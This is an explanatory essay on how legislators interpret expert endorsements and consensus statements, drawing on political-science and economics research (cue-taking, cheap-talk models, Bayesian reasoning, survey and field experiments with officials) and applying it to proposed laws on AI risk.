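# Expert endorsement and legislation on AI risk

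## What an expert endorsement tells a legislator

An expert endorsement is a public statement, by people with recognised knowledge of a subject, that a claim is true or that a policy is good. It may be testimony before a committee, a letter about a particular bill, or a consensus statement, which many experts sign or write together to show that they agree. Legislators receive endorsements in most of the technical fields they regulate. In the 2020s, a growing number have concerned frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The gravest danger under discussion is extinction risk from AI, the possibility that such systems kill everyone, either because people lose control of them or because someone uses them as a weapon.

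Few legislators can work out alone how large the risk from AI is, or whether a given law would reduce it, so they often ask whether experts support a proposal. Legislators may want different things from the answer, and experts may have their own reasons for endorsing the proposal. Political scientists and economists studied both problems long before AI became a policy issue, often with farm subsidies, insurance or immigration in mind.

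### Too many bills and too little time

In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives voted unanimously to honour Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for, among other things, his "unconventional techniques involving population control". Representative Tom Moore had written the resolution as a prank on his colleagues, and he tabled it after the vote. Zelizer (2018) tells this story at the start of *Legislating while Learning*, a study of how legislators learn about bills. He also describes a costlier accident in West Virginia, where legislators meant to give teachers a smaller pay rise but passed the wrong version of the bill and gave them the full one.

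Zelizer attributes this to workload rather than laziness. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), he writes that members face thousands of proposals a session, far more than anyone can study. The political scientist Christian Fong read bills that had come before Congress and asked himself how he would vote. He told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that he could make no sense of perhaps three quarters of them, even though he knew his own opinions and had no re-election to worry about. He gives the example of a firm economic conservative from Michigan, who may still have no idea what to do about a bill on driftnet bycatch, the animals that fishing nets catch by accident.

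Members in such cases mostly lack technical knowledge. They tend to know which voters and donors a bill will anger, but not whether a proposed test of an AI model would detect the danger it is meant to find. Zelizer traces this diagnosis to formal theorists of the 1980s, who added that each member has little reason to acquire expertise, since everybody benefits from one person's work, and no credible way to pass it on. Members also have little help. A British MP works with a handful of staff, and the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

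The surveys that Zelizer reviews found legislators overwhelmed with information and unsure which of it to trust. Another report on AI risk therefore does little for a busy legislator, who may get much more from the judgement of a trusted person who has read it.

### Following someone who knows

Political scientists call this cue-taking: forming a position by following a trusted person or group instead of studying the matter. The classic account is Kingdon's *Congressmen's Voting Decisions*. For the first edition, Kingdon interviewed House members in 1969 about their votes on fifteen issues and compared seven possible influences on each vote: constituents, fellow members, party and committee leaders, interest groups, the administration, staff, and the media and other reading. He found that no single influence dominated the rest. But according to Zelizer, whom Grossmann also interviewed, members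 told Kingdon that they looked to somebody else for a cue well over half the time.

Zelizer questioned that figure because a member may consult a friend only to check a position he would have taken anyway, and friends in politics mostly agree to begin with. Fong partly avoided this problem by studying members who joined a committee in the middle of a session. Such a member starts to learn the committee's subject while nearly everything else in Congress stays the same. Colleagues who had been cosponsoring the member's bills, or publicly putting their names to them, then voted with the member about 3.9 more times over a session on bills in the committee's field. That is a larger change than it sounds, because such pairs already voted together 73% of the time and had little disagreement left to remove.

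In Fong's account, the ideal adviser knows far more than the legislator and wants the same things. An outside scientist easily meets the first condition, but the legislator has to guess whether she meets the second.

Outside groups can also supply cues. In *Cue-Taking in Congress*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019) studied the organisations whose endorsements are mentioned in Dear Colleague letters, which members of Congress send to ask other members to support a bill. Endorsements from particularly well-connected interest groups helped a bill gain cosponsors early in the process, when members knew little about it. A few dozen AI researchers who have never dealt with Congress lack those connections and may not have the same effect. In earlier work on the Senate, Box-Steffensmeier, Ryan and Sokhey (2015) noted that party lines or instructions from leaders guide members on many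 major issues, but that most of what Congress does is neither divisive nor prominent, and on those matters members sometimes have to rely on colleagues. If AI follows that pattern, outside experts should have the most influence while a bill is obscure, and less once the parties have taken sides on it.

### What the question can be asking for

A legislator who asks "do experts support this?" may want to know whether the problem is real, and she then reads an endorsement as a credibility signal, or evidence that it is. A colleague who already believes in the problem may want to know whether the policy would work and whether he could defend it in public, so he needs the same endorsement to be a viability signal. Some legislators mainly want political cover, so they can protect themselves from blame by pointing to the experts who backed the decision.

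Which experts matter depends on what the legislator needs from the endorsement. Researchers who build or study AI systems can help judge whether the systems are dangerous, though disagreement among them weakens the credibility signal. Many of them know little about whether an agency could enforce a licence, what compliance would cost a small firm or whether a court would strike the law down, so a viability signal also requires lawyers, regulators, auditors and economists. Political cover depends on the endorsers' public standing, and a letter from three Nobel laureates can provide it even to a legislator it did not persuade.

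Scholars who study how governments use research have made similar distinctions. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, listed seven meanings of "using research", which later writers have often condensed into a few types. In instrumental use, a finding helps to settle a decision. In conceptual use, it changes how officials understand a problem, perhaps years before any decision. In legitimating use, which some writers call symbolic, people cite research to justify a position they hold for other reasons. Weiss also included a tactical use, in which officials point to research under way as a reason not to act yet. When a legislator says he will wait for the experts to agree on AI, his words alone don't show whether he means it or is politely refusing.

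Two years earlier, Weiss had suggested that officials use research more to orient themselves to a problem than to find solutions. Conaway discusses Weiss's article in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*. If Weiss is right, statements by AI experts should work better as credibility signals than as viability signals.

Boswell (2008), in *The political functions of expert knowledge*, distinguished two symbolic uses of expertise. In the legitimizing use, an organisation visibly draws on expertise to strengthen its standing and its claim to resources or control over a policy area. In the substantiating use, it borrows experts' authority to support a particular position that others contest. Boswell (2009), in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge*, argued that policymakers are just as likely to value research for these reasons as for any improvement in policy, especially where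 a policy area is contentious and risky. AI risk fits that description well. Her main case is European immigration policy, however, and her theory is about organisations protecting their budgets and remits, not individual legislators protecting their seats. Applying it to legislators who seek political cover seems reasonable, but that extends the theory beyond organisations.

### Agreement on a risk and agreement on a remedy

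Experts can agree that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and still disagree about whether a legislature should respond with licensing, liability, compulsory testing, a research programme, or nothing yet. A bill is worth passing only if the risk is real and the bill would reduce it without unacceptable drawbacks. Suppose a legislator thinks the risk is 60% likely to be real and gives the bill a 30% chance of helping if it is. She then puts the chance that the bill does any good at 18%. A consensus statement that raises her belief in the risk from 60% to 90% raises that chance only to 27%. If evidence about the bill then raised its chance of helping from 30% to 60%, the overall chance would be 54%. More warnings about the danger would still be useful to her, but she lacks evidence about whether the bill would work.

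Esterling (2004), in *The Political Economy of Expertise*, studied this other kind. He argued that interest groups do more than promote their members' interests, and also encourage Congress to pass policies that are likely to succeed and avoid those too likely to fail. His three cases differ in how much people knew about the proposed policy. For emissions trading, in which firms buy and sell permits to pollute, the Environmental Protection Agency had run experiments that gave grounds for confidence, and Congress wrote trading into the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. School choice suffered from uncertainty and muddled concepts, and research on health maintenance organisations (prepaid medical plans) suffered from methodological ambiguities. A shortage of experts is unlikely to explain these differences, since Congress spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on policy-relevant knowledge,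 according to a 2005 review of the book. AI regulation has a short record, and its advocates have had little evidence comparable to the emissions trading experiments.

When experts agree on a remedy, they can sometimes help defeat a strong lobby. Economists had complained for decades that farm subsidies wasted money. In 1995 the Freedom to Farm Act, which both the Republicans in Congress and President Clinton endorsed, set out to replace the subsidies with general payments that would decline over time. Posner and Conlan, in *The Politics of Expertise*, credit the consensus among economists with prompting the change. The plan's promise of lower federal spending, which is popular, also helped. But the economists had agreed on a solution as well as on the problem, which gave legislators something they could turn into a bill.

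### Advice from someone who gains by it

An expert may have a stake in what the legislator decides. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model of this situation, in which a better-informed sender passes a message to a receiver, whose action affects them both. They proved that when the two want different things, the sender reports only a range that contains what she knows, rather than exactly what she knows. Her report is more informative the closer their preferences are.

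Suppose the danger of an AI system lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The expert knows the danger but wants the rule 0.1 stricter than that. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the rule's strictness and the strictness that side wants. If the legislator believed every figure the expert gave him, she would add 0.1 to the danger. He would foresee this and subtract 0.1, so she would add more, and soon he could learn nothing from exact figures. She can still credibly report whether the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). He then sets the strictness at the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. She has no reason to lie, because even at a danger of exactly 0.3 she wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If she wanted the rule at least 0.25 stricter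 than he does, even this report would not be credible, and he would learn nothing from her.

In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2024), full honesty is possible when the adviser and listener have the same interests, but messages convey no information when their interests are directly opposed. Most expert advisers fall in between. The model suggests that suspicion about an expert's motives should weaken the credibility of exact advice, such as the size of a budget or the threshold at which a rule applies, more than that of a plain statement that the danger is high.

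All this assumes cheap talk, a term that Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* reserves for claims that the listener cannot verify and the speaker can lie about without direct penalty. Kartik places this at one end of a continuum. At the other end, a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Scientists can damage their reputations by lying, so their statements are not purely cheap talk. Listeners have most reason to believe a costly signal, a statement made believable by what the speaker gives up to make it. A researcher at an AI company who publicly backs a rule that her employer opposes puts her job at some risk. A professor gives up nothing by asking Congress to fund the kind of research his own laboratory does. His motive affects how much a legislator can learn from his support, but not whether the research is worth funding.

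Even interested parties can be useful guides if the listener knows what they want. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed Californian voters who faced five complicated ballot initiatives on insurance reform. Voters who knew little about the initiatives but knew where the insurance industry stood voted much like well-informed ones. Someone who wants cheaper car insurance can learn a fair amount from what insurers oppose. In *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?*, a newspaper article published during California's recall election, Lupia added that such shortcuts work best when there are enough competing endorsers and voters can see who is paying.

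Both conditions are harder to meet for AI. Everyone could guess what insurers wanted, but the interests of AI endorsers are less clear, which makes their endorsements a poor shortcut for legislators. Many leading AI experts work or used to work for the companies that a law would regulate, or receive grants from people with strong views on the subject. When an AI company supports regulation, a legislator can read this as honest alarm or as an attempt to impose costs on smaller rivals.

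### The arithmetic of an endorsement

A legislator can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to calculate how much an endorsement raises the probability that a bill is good. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 bills are good, so the prior probability that any one of them is good is 20%. A neutral expert endorses 80% of the good bills and 20% of the bad ones, which comes to 160 of each, so a bill she endorses has a 50% chance of being good. An expert who gains from the bills endorses 90% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones, which comes to 180 good bills and 560 bad ones. A bill he endorses has about a 24% chance of being good, only slightly above the original 20%.

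| What the legislator learns | How often, if the bill is good | How often, if the bill is bad | Probability that the bill is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 20% |
| A neutral expert endorses it | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| An expert who gains from it endorses it | 90% | 70% | 24% |
| Two neutral experts endorse it independently | 64% | 4% | 80% |
| Two neutral experts endorse it, one copying the other | 80% | 20% | 50% |
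| A neutral expert refuses to endorse it | 20% | 80% | 6% |
| An expert who gains from it refuses to endorse it | 10% | 30% | 8% |
| An expert who loses by it endorses it | 40% | 5% | 67% |

The value of an endorsement depends on the ratio between the second column and the third. The interested expert endorses more of the good bills than the neutral expert does, but his endorsement is worth much less because he also endorses most of the bad ones. Six such experts, each judging independently, would have to endorse a bill to raise the legislator's confidence that it is good above 50%. An endorsement from an expert who loses by the bill is a costly signal. He seldom endorses anything, but when he does, his endorsement counts for more than a neutral expert's.

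A long list of signatures is weaker evidence when signatories copy each other. Two neutral experts who judge separately bring the probability to 80%. If the second signs whatever the first has signed, the probability is only 50%, the same as with one expert, and a hundred more such signatures wouldn't raise it. Real signatories fall between these cases, since they read the same papers and know each other but don't simply copy, and a legislator can seldom tell how independent their judgments are.

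Refusals can be as informative as endorsements, so it makes sense for a legislator to ask which experts declined to support a bill. Legislators hear of refusals less often because advocates naturally bring along the experts who said yes. Suppose an advocate asks ten neutral experts and mentions one endorsement if he gets any. He is practically certain to get one for a good bill, but he also gets one 89% of the time for a bad bill. A legislator who knows this and hears that "an expert supports this" should raise her estimate that the bill is good from 20% to only about 22%.

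Nobody knows these rates for real experts, so legislators have to guess them. That leaves room for motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it suits what one already believes or wants. A legislator who dislikes a bill can put the experts who endorse it in the row for experts who gain from it, while one who likes the bill can call the same experts neutral. Both then apply the rule correctly but reach very different conclusions.

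### From attention to law

Expert support can have an effect without leading to a law. Its effects on legislators can be separated into five stages. The first is attention, when a legislator or an aide reads the material, replies or agrees to a meeting. The second is changed belief, when the legislator thinks differently about the risk or the policy. The third is a public position, which is a commitment that others can see, such as a speech, a signature or a cosponsorship. The fourth is a bill drafted and introduced in the legislature, and the fifth is an enacted law.

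Measuring influence by stages has a precedent. Landry's *Climbing the Ladder*, a study based on 1,129 Canadian social scientists, contrasts two ways of measuring the use of research. In the "product" view, research is used when a single study leads to a particular decision, while in the "process" view, use can build up over several steps. For AI policy, the product view would capture very little before a law passes and would miss most of what expert statements do.

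The stages come in a natural order, but a legislator can skip some of them. The law review article *Good Intentions* argues that members often vote in deference to the colleagues who studied a bill, without having a real view of its text. A member can therefore take a public position without changing their beliefs, and political cover may work this way. The reverse also happens when a briefing persuades a member who then does nothing about it.

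If experts endorse a bill and it passes, that does not show that the endorsement helped. Zelizer points out that party leaders and committees choose when to share expertise. Advocates may also collect signatures for bills that already look likely to pass. To measure the effect of the information itself, researchers have to randomly choose which officials receive it.

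## A survey experiment that told 690 American officials what experts had found

In March 2018 the political scientist Nathan Lee ran a survey experiment, a study that gives randomly chosen respondents different texts and compares their answers. His respondents were 690 American local officials, state legislators and legislative staffers. Before giving their views on a policy, some read a single sentence on what experts had found about it, and others did not.

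Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, drew opposite predictions from two lines of research. Studies of ordinary citizens have found many biases in how people judge political information, and officials are if anything more partisan than citizens. But officials who get the facts wrong may harm their constituents, which gives them a reason to be accurate that most citizens lack.

### Three policies on which experts agreed

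The three policies were needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified (GMO) crops, and rent control. Local or state governments can adopt all of them, so his respondents might have to decide on them. Lee could also cite an established expert finding on each one. Needle exchanges, which give drug users clean syringes, reduce the spread of HIV. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had concluded in 2016 that genetically modified crops are no more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Most economists think rent control does more harm than good to the supply of housing.

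Lee also wanted findings that would suit different parties. Democrats tend to like the finding on needle exchanges, and Republicans the one on rent control. Political support for bans on GMO crops has come mostly from the left, although unease about such food is common in both parties. If officials accept only the findings that suit them, Democrats should shift toward the experts' view on needle exchanges but not on rent control, and Republicans should do the reverse. With a single issue, Lee couldn't have distinguished this from one party trusting experts more in general.

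He measured the effect in two ways. The between-subject design compares officials who read the sentence with officials who did not. The before-and-after design compares the same officials' answers before and after reading it, which gives a more precise estimate and shows each official's initial answer. But officials who answer a question, read a sentence about it and then see the question again can easily guess what the researcher is looking for.

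### How far the officials moved

| Policy | Change in perceived expert agreement | Change in policy preference, towards the expert finding |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges | 10 points | 4 points (not statistically significant) |
| Bans on GMO crops | 8 points | 8 points |
| Rent control | 14 points | 9 points |

The middle column is less interesting because officials who have just read what experts found may only be repeating it when asked what experts think. The changes in policy preference are harder to explain that way, and on two of the three policies they are fairly large for one sentence from a stranger. On needle exchanges, officials learned about as much about the experts as on the other policies, but their preferences moved by only 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

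An official can accept that needle exchanges reduce HIV and still oppose them because she thinks they condone drug use or because her voters don't want one nearby. Political scientists would not call this motivated reasoning, which concerns how people judge evidence, because she accepts the evidence but gives more weight to something else.

Of the stages of uptake, Lee measured changed belief and preferences reported in a survey. Answering a survey doesn't commit an official to a public position. Field experiments get closer to measuring that commitment because they track what officials do after a real email or briefing.

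### Whether officials discounted findings they disliked

Lee found that officials in both parties moved towards the expert finding whether or not it suited their side, and those who started furthest from it moved most. This counts against motivated reasoning, which predicts that the people with most to lose from a finding will resist it hardest, or even move away from it. Someone who simply learns from evidence should move more when a finding is further from what she believed, because she has more to correct.

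Lee's result is good evidence against stubborn refusal and against a backlash, but officials could be discounting unwelcome findings quite heavily and still produce it. Suppose officials rate their confidence in a policy from 0 to 100 and the expert finding implies a rating of 90. If one official starts at 30, another starts at 80, and each closes a fifth of the gap to 90, the first moves 12 points and the second moves 2. If the first official dislikes the finding and gives it only half the weight, she closes a tenth of the gap and moves 6 points, still three times as far as the second. She would move less than the second official only if she closed less than a thirtieth of the gap.

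*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) found a similar pattern among the public. People on the political right started with lower estimates of scientific agreement and corrected them slightly more than people on the left did, so the message narrowed the gap between the two groups. But people on the right gave the message less weight. When a left-leaning and a right-leaning person started with the same estimate, the left-leaning one was likely to move further.

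Ceiling effects make the comparison between parties harder still. A Democrat who already strongly supports needle exchanges can't report any more support, so her unchanged answer doesn't show how she treats welcome evidence. If the party that likes a finding is often near the top of the scale already, the two parties can appear to respond equally when they don't.

The sample was also small for comparing the parties. Suppose half of the 690 officials read the sentence, half belonged to each party, and they split about evenly on a yes-or-no question. The margin of error would be about 7.5 percentage points either way for the overall effect and about 15 points for the difference between the parties' effects, so the experiment would usually miss it if the sentence moved one party 10 points more than the other. Lee's before-and-after comparison is more precise than this, and graded answers would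 help too, but failing to detect a difference between the parties does not show that there was none.

Some officials may also have given the answer they thought the researcher wanted, which survey researchers call a demand effect. This is a particular worry because it would push Democrats and Republicans in the same direction on every issue, which is what Lee observed. The needle exchange result is some evidence against a demand effect, since officials who only wanted to please the researcher would probably have changed their stated preference there too.

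### Danish councillors who misread a table

An earlier experiment on politicians had very different results. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, emailed a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark in November 2014, and 954 took part. The councillors first said whether they preferred public or private organisations to provide public services, a lasting dispute in Danish local politics. Later in the survey they saw invented figures on two suppliers and had to say which performed better, without a "don't know" option.

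Councillors had to do some arithmetic to find the one right answer. In one version, a table gave the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied parents at two schools, and they had to work out that 84% were satisfied at one and 75% at the other. For example, if 150 of 200 parents are satisfied at one school and 84 of 100 at another, the first has more satisfied parents but a lower satisfaction rate. Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B. In these placebo groups, and similar ones about road maintenance, 73% to 77% answered correctly, whatever their politics. Others saw similar figures with the suppliers labelled public and private. The share answering correctly was then 84% to 98% among those whose views the table most strongly confirmed, and 38% to 61% among those whose views it most strongly contradicted.

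Baekgaard and colleagues then tested whether more evidence would help. They gave councillors one, three or five sets of results on rehabilitation after injuries, all pointing the same way, and expected prior views to matter less as the evidence accumulated. Where the private provider did better, the gap between councillors who liked the answer and those who disliked it instead grew from 28 to 50 points, mostly because those who liked it got better at the task while the others changed little. The gap also grew where the public provider did better, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is safer to say that extra evidence failed to help than that it did harm. A comparison sample of about 1,000 Danish citizens showed a bias similar in size to the politicians'.

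The researchers thought motivated reasoning was a more likely explanation than doubt based on experience, because the question asked for a judgement on the figures alone. A councillor with long experience of good public schools might reasonably doubt one table that favours a private school, but this explanation also fits poorly with the finding that prior views mattered more as the evidence grew.

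Other studies have also found motivated reasoning among elected politicians, but two survey experiments that repeated and extended this kind of test with public officials found only limited support for it (Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues, 2024, *Public officials’ motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*). The experiments also found no sign that officials read information less accurately when the subject was politically prominent.

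### Why the two studies can both be right

The councillors in the Danish experiment had to interpret a confusing table themselves. Those who liked their first impression could stop there, while those who disliked it had a reason to check the arithmetic. Lee gave officials the conclusion, which left much less to misread. If this is the main difference between the experiments, an expert who states a conclusion can help a legislator avoid misreading the evidence in a way that a report full of data cannot.

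The topics also differ. The proper role of the private sector is close to central to the divide between left and right in Denmark, and the survey had asked councillors about it shortly before, while few American politicians build a career on their view of GMO crops. The Danish figures were also openly fictitious, so a councillor could give the answer her side would like without consequence, whereas Lee's sentences described the real world.

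The two studies also measured different things. Baekgaard and colleagues counted right answers, while Lee measured how far officials' views moved towards the experts' findings. An official who gives an unwelcome finding half the weight it deserves would look biased in the first study and responsive in the second. My best reading is that most officials shift their views towards expert findings they dislike, but less than they should.

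### Strong studies, weak studies and large effects

Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe a more recent experiment in *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, an article on Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers. They surveyed 232 elected local officials in the United States, including mayors, council members, county commissioners and school board members. The survey covered four policies, two that appeal to conservatives and two that appeal to liberals: focused deterrence (a policing strategy), stand-your-ground laws, cash assistance and rent control. Each official read either strong or weak evidence, taken from real sources, on two of the policies. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. For cash assistance, the strong version drew on scholarly reviews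 of American programmes, while the weak one cited a local news story about a small programme in Birmingham, Alabama.

Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence hardly changed it. Conservatives were more likely than others to find weak evidence on rent control convincing, but this difference disappeared when the evidence was strong. They were less persuaded than others by evidence on cash assistance, even when it was strong. Ideology made little difference on the other two policies.

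These results broadly support Lee, but the experiment was small. If the researchers divided the officials evenly, only about 58 people read the strong evidence on any one policy, and the article gives no margins of error. The 232 participants came from a contact list of more than 15,000, and officials who answer academic surveys may well respect research more than those who don't.

The results for rent control suggest that officials who respond to evidence will not necessarily reach the right answer. Lee's officials read an expert finding against rent control and became less favourable to it. Officials in the later experiment read strong research on rent control and became more favourable, by over one point. Both texts may have been accurate, since rent control can protect existing tenants and still reduce the supply of housing. An advocate may therefore be able to move a legislator in either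 direction by choosing which accurate finding she hears.

Officials may also be poor at telling strong evidence from weak when nobody summarises it for them. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, surveyed 1,713 employees of American local governments, only 2.5% of them elected. Each saw tables describing two imaginary programme evaluations, whose 15 features the researchers varied at random, and said which programme, if either, they would recommend. Respondents were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. They were only 2.2 points more likely to recommend a programme evaluated by a randomised experiment, the best method on offer, than one evaluated by a focus group, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points.

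The respondents rated the same kind of study as more rigorous when it reported a large effect. Favourable political conditions, such as a supportive council, added 8.9 points compared with unfavourable ones, well above the most that research quality could add. Only 0.7% of the people contacted responded, and over 70% of respondents were Democrats, so the exact numbers may not hold for officials in general.

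This seems to contradict the experiment with 232 officials, in which the strength of the evidence mattered a great deal. But in that experiment the strong message differed from the weak one in several ways, and officials read it as a short text that made the weight of the research obvious. In the tables of Spohn and colleagues, the method was one line among fifteen. An official who ignores that line might still respond if an expert told her that the research was solid.

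Policymakers do value such advice. Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to offer policymakers choices between programmes meant to raise school enrolment. The policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect was 5.4 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it, and most programmes don't raise enrolment by that much in total. They would accept an effect 6.4 points smaller if the programme had been evaluated in their own country. The expert's recommendation looks more like a viability signal than a credibility signal, since a local expert knows the place and can say whether a programme would work there.

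### How the public responds to a scientific consensus

Far more experiments have tested the effect of telling people about expert agreement on ordinary citizens than on officials. In most of them, some participants read that nearly all scientists agree on a fact, such as human-caused climate change, and others read nothing about agreement. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 such experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. It reports effects as g, the difference between two groups' average answers in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary.

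A single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by g = 0.55 and their own belief in the fact by g = 0.12. The average person who read the message gave a higher estimate of agreement than about 71% of those who had not read it, but believed the fact more strongly than only about 55% of them. The effects were smaller in experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, at 0.36 on perceived agreement and 0.08 on belief, and the effect on belief could be zero.

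Telling people that experts agree can raise their estimate of that agreement while barely changing their support for policy. In the 27-country test, 10,527 people read either a control text or one of two messages about climate change. The message that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change raised perceived agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, belief in climate change by 0.06 and belief that humans cause it by 0.10. Support for public action rose by only 0.02, which is close to zero.

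Other researchers are more optimistic about policy support. The Gateway Belief Model holds that correcting people's perception of the expert consensus slightly changes their beliefs and worries, which together increase support for action. According to *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), highlighting the consensus increases support for public action on climate change. The disagreement is partly about method. A small effect that passes through several steps is hard to detect by comparing two groups directly, but a statistical model of the steps can detect it. The model's estimate is reliable only if each step causes the next, as the model assumes. On vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that messages raised perceived consensus by about 10 percentage points and that people who perceived more consensus supported vaccination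 more, but it found no evidence that perceiving more consensus caused the greater support.

By comparison, Lee's officials look unusually responsive. On bans of GMO crops, their policy preferences moved as far as their view of the experts did, and on rent control about two thirds as far. These ratios are rough, because the questions differ and people's answers to them vary by different amounts. Still, differences in the messages probably explain part of the gap between officials and the public. A statement that the climate is changing leaves open what a government should do about it. Lee's messages were about the policy's consequences or the danger it was meant to prevent, so an official who believed them had a direct reason to change her mind about the policy.

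A Spanish experiment on one of Lee's topics, *When experts matter*, supports this explanation. It surveyed 5,087 people and found that messages about the scientific consensus on genetically modified organisms strengthened the belief that they are safe and reduced support for banning them. Similar messages about vaccines did not change beliefs. Misperceptions about genetically modified organisms were particularly common in the sample, so there were more of them to correct.

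### From settled findings to AI risk

Lee chose policies on which experts had largely settled the facts. AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and a legislator who asks about expert opinion may hear that too. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, participants who read that a high proportion of scientists agreed raised their average estimate of agreement from about 79% to 92%, while those who read that agreement was relatively low reduced theirs from 79% to 67%. An honest summary of divided experts could therefore leave a legislator less convinced that experts are worried.

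The second message in the 27-country test added that 88% of surveyed climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It did no more than the first to increase worry, support for action or the belief that there is a crisis. The researchers suggest that 88% may have been too low to persuade people, but participants had already guessed about 84% on average, so they learned little from the figure. Many legislators know less about what AI experts think, so a message may influence them more, though its effect should shrink as they hear the same warnings repeatedly.

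The kind of claim also matters. An official who doubts what experts say about needle exchanges can ask to see counts of HIV infections in cities with and without them. There are no such data on extinctions caused by AI, so a legislator who hears that experts fear one has to rely much more on her opinion of the experts.

That opinion appears to matter even on climate change, where data are plentiful. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, found that people given a message about the scientific consensus also came to see climate scientists as more credible. This accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change, and the scientists' perceived skill mattered most. The share is an estimate from a statistical model, because the researchers could assign people a message but not an opinion of scientists. But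 two further texts designed to improve people's view of climate scientists increased belief beyond what the consensus message had achieved.

An expert consensus on AI might have less effect through this route. Legislators who distrust AI experts suspect their motives and seldom doubt their skill. Evidence that many experts agree does little to remove that suspicion if all of them stand to gain.

The officials in Lee's experiment also heard from only one side. After the sentence on rent control, they didn't hear from an economist who defended rent control, or from a landlord or tenant who would remember how they voted. A legislator considering an AI bill usually hears from well-qualified people on both sides and has to choose whom to believe.

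## Field experiments with legislators, including one on AI policy

The officials Lee surveyed had agreed to take part, and they had the expert finding in front of them when they gave their views. But when an advocate emails a legislator, an aide may delete the message unread. Field experiments test real contacts like this, and at least one was about AI policy.

### An email about AI to every state legislator

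Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, studied what would make a legislator look at material about AI. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of more than 7,300 American state legislators, inviting the legislators to a webinar that the researchers held that December.

They wrote six versions of the email and assigned them at random. Some versions told a story, others gave expert information as neutral facts with fact sheets attached, and the control versions described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of content came with one of two frames, emphasising either technological competition or the ethics of AI. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

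The researchers counted clicks on the story or fact sheet, registrations for the webinar and attendance at it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34%. Legislators engaged equally with both frames, and Schiff and Schiff add in their own account of the study that this held for both parties.

Both increases are relative, and that account doesn't give the underlying engagement rates. If each kind of content went to a third of the offices, or about 2,430, a 5% engagement rate in the control group would mean 122 offices engaged, compared with 156 for expert information and 163 for stories. At a 20% control rate, the numbers would be 486, 622 and 651. At the 5% rate, expert information would have engaged only 34 more offices nationwide. In both cases, the difference between stories and expert information could easily be due to chance, so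 the experiment is not evidence that stories work better.

The control group also received an email from the same think tank, so the 28% increase is the effect of adding facts about AI to the email. The effect of being contacted by the think tank is unknown. Part of the increase may come from the different links in the emails, because an aide has more reason to open a fact sheet on AI than a think tank's website.

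Stories may help on other subjects too, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. Researchers there ran five randomised trials of 5,946 to 11,212 emails each, sending policymakers fact sheets on substance use with or without a personal story. But they wrote only to people who already championed the issue, while most recipients of the AI emails had probably given AI little thought.

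### Which legislators engaged

Some American state legislatures meet for about a month a year, while others, which political scientists call more professional, have long sessions and many full-time staff. Legislators in the more professional legislatures engaged much more with the emails, perhaps because they had staff to read them. Engagement was also higher in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

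Schiff and Schiff see a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most but are the hardest to reach by email. For an advocate with limited time, the easiest audience would be a well-staffed legislature that has not yet dealt with AI. Such legislatures become rarer as more states pass AI laws.

### Information without an endorsement

The researchers' "expert information" came in fact sheets from a think tank and was not an expert endorsement. Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, an earlier account of the same work, more accurately calls it "technical information". The experiment did not vary whether well-known scientists backed a bill, so it can't show whether a list of eminent signatories would have attracted more or less attention than the fact sheets.

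The experiment also took place about a year before ChatGPT's release. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist who counted 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, discusses that period in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy* (2025) and says his data are already dated. When the host asked whether legislators were responding to talk of human extinction or mass unemployment, he said they were treating AI as a fairly normal policy problem. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff write in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that early AI policymaking in the United States appeared bipartisan.

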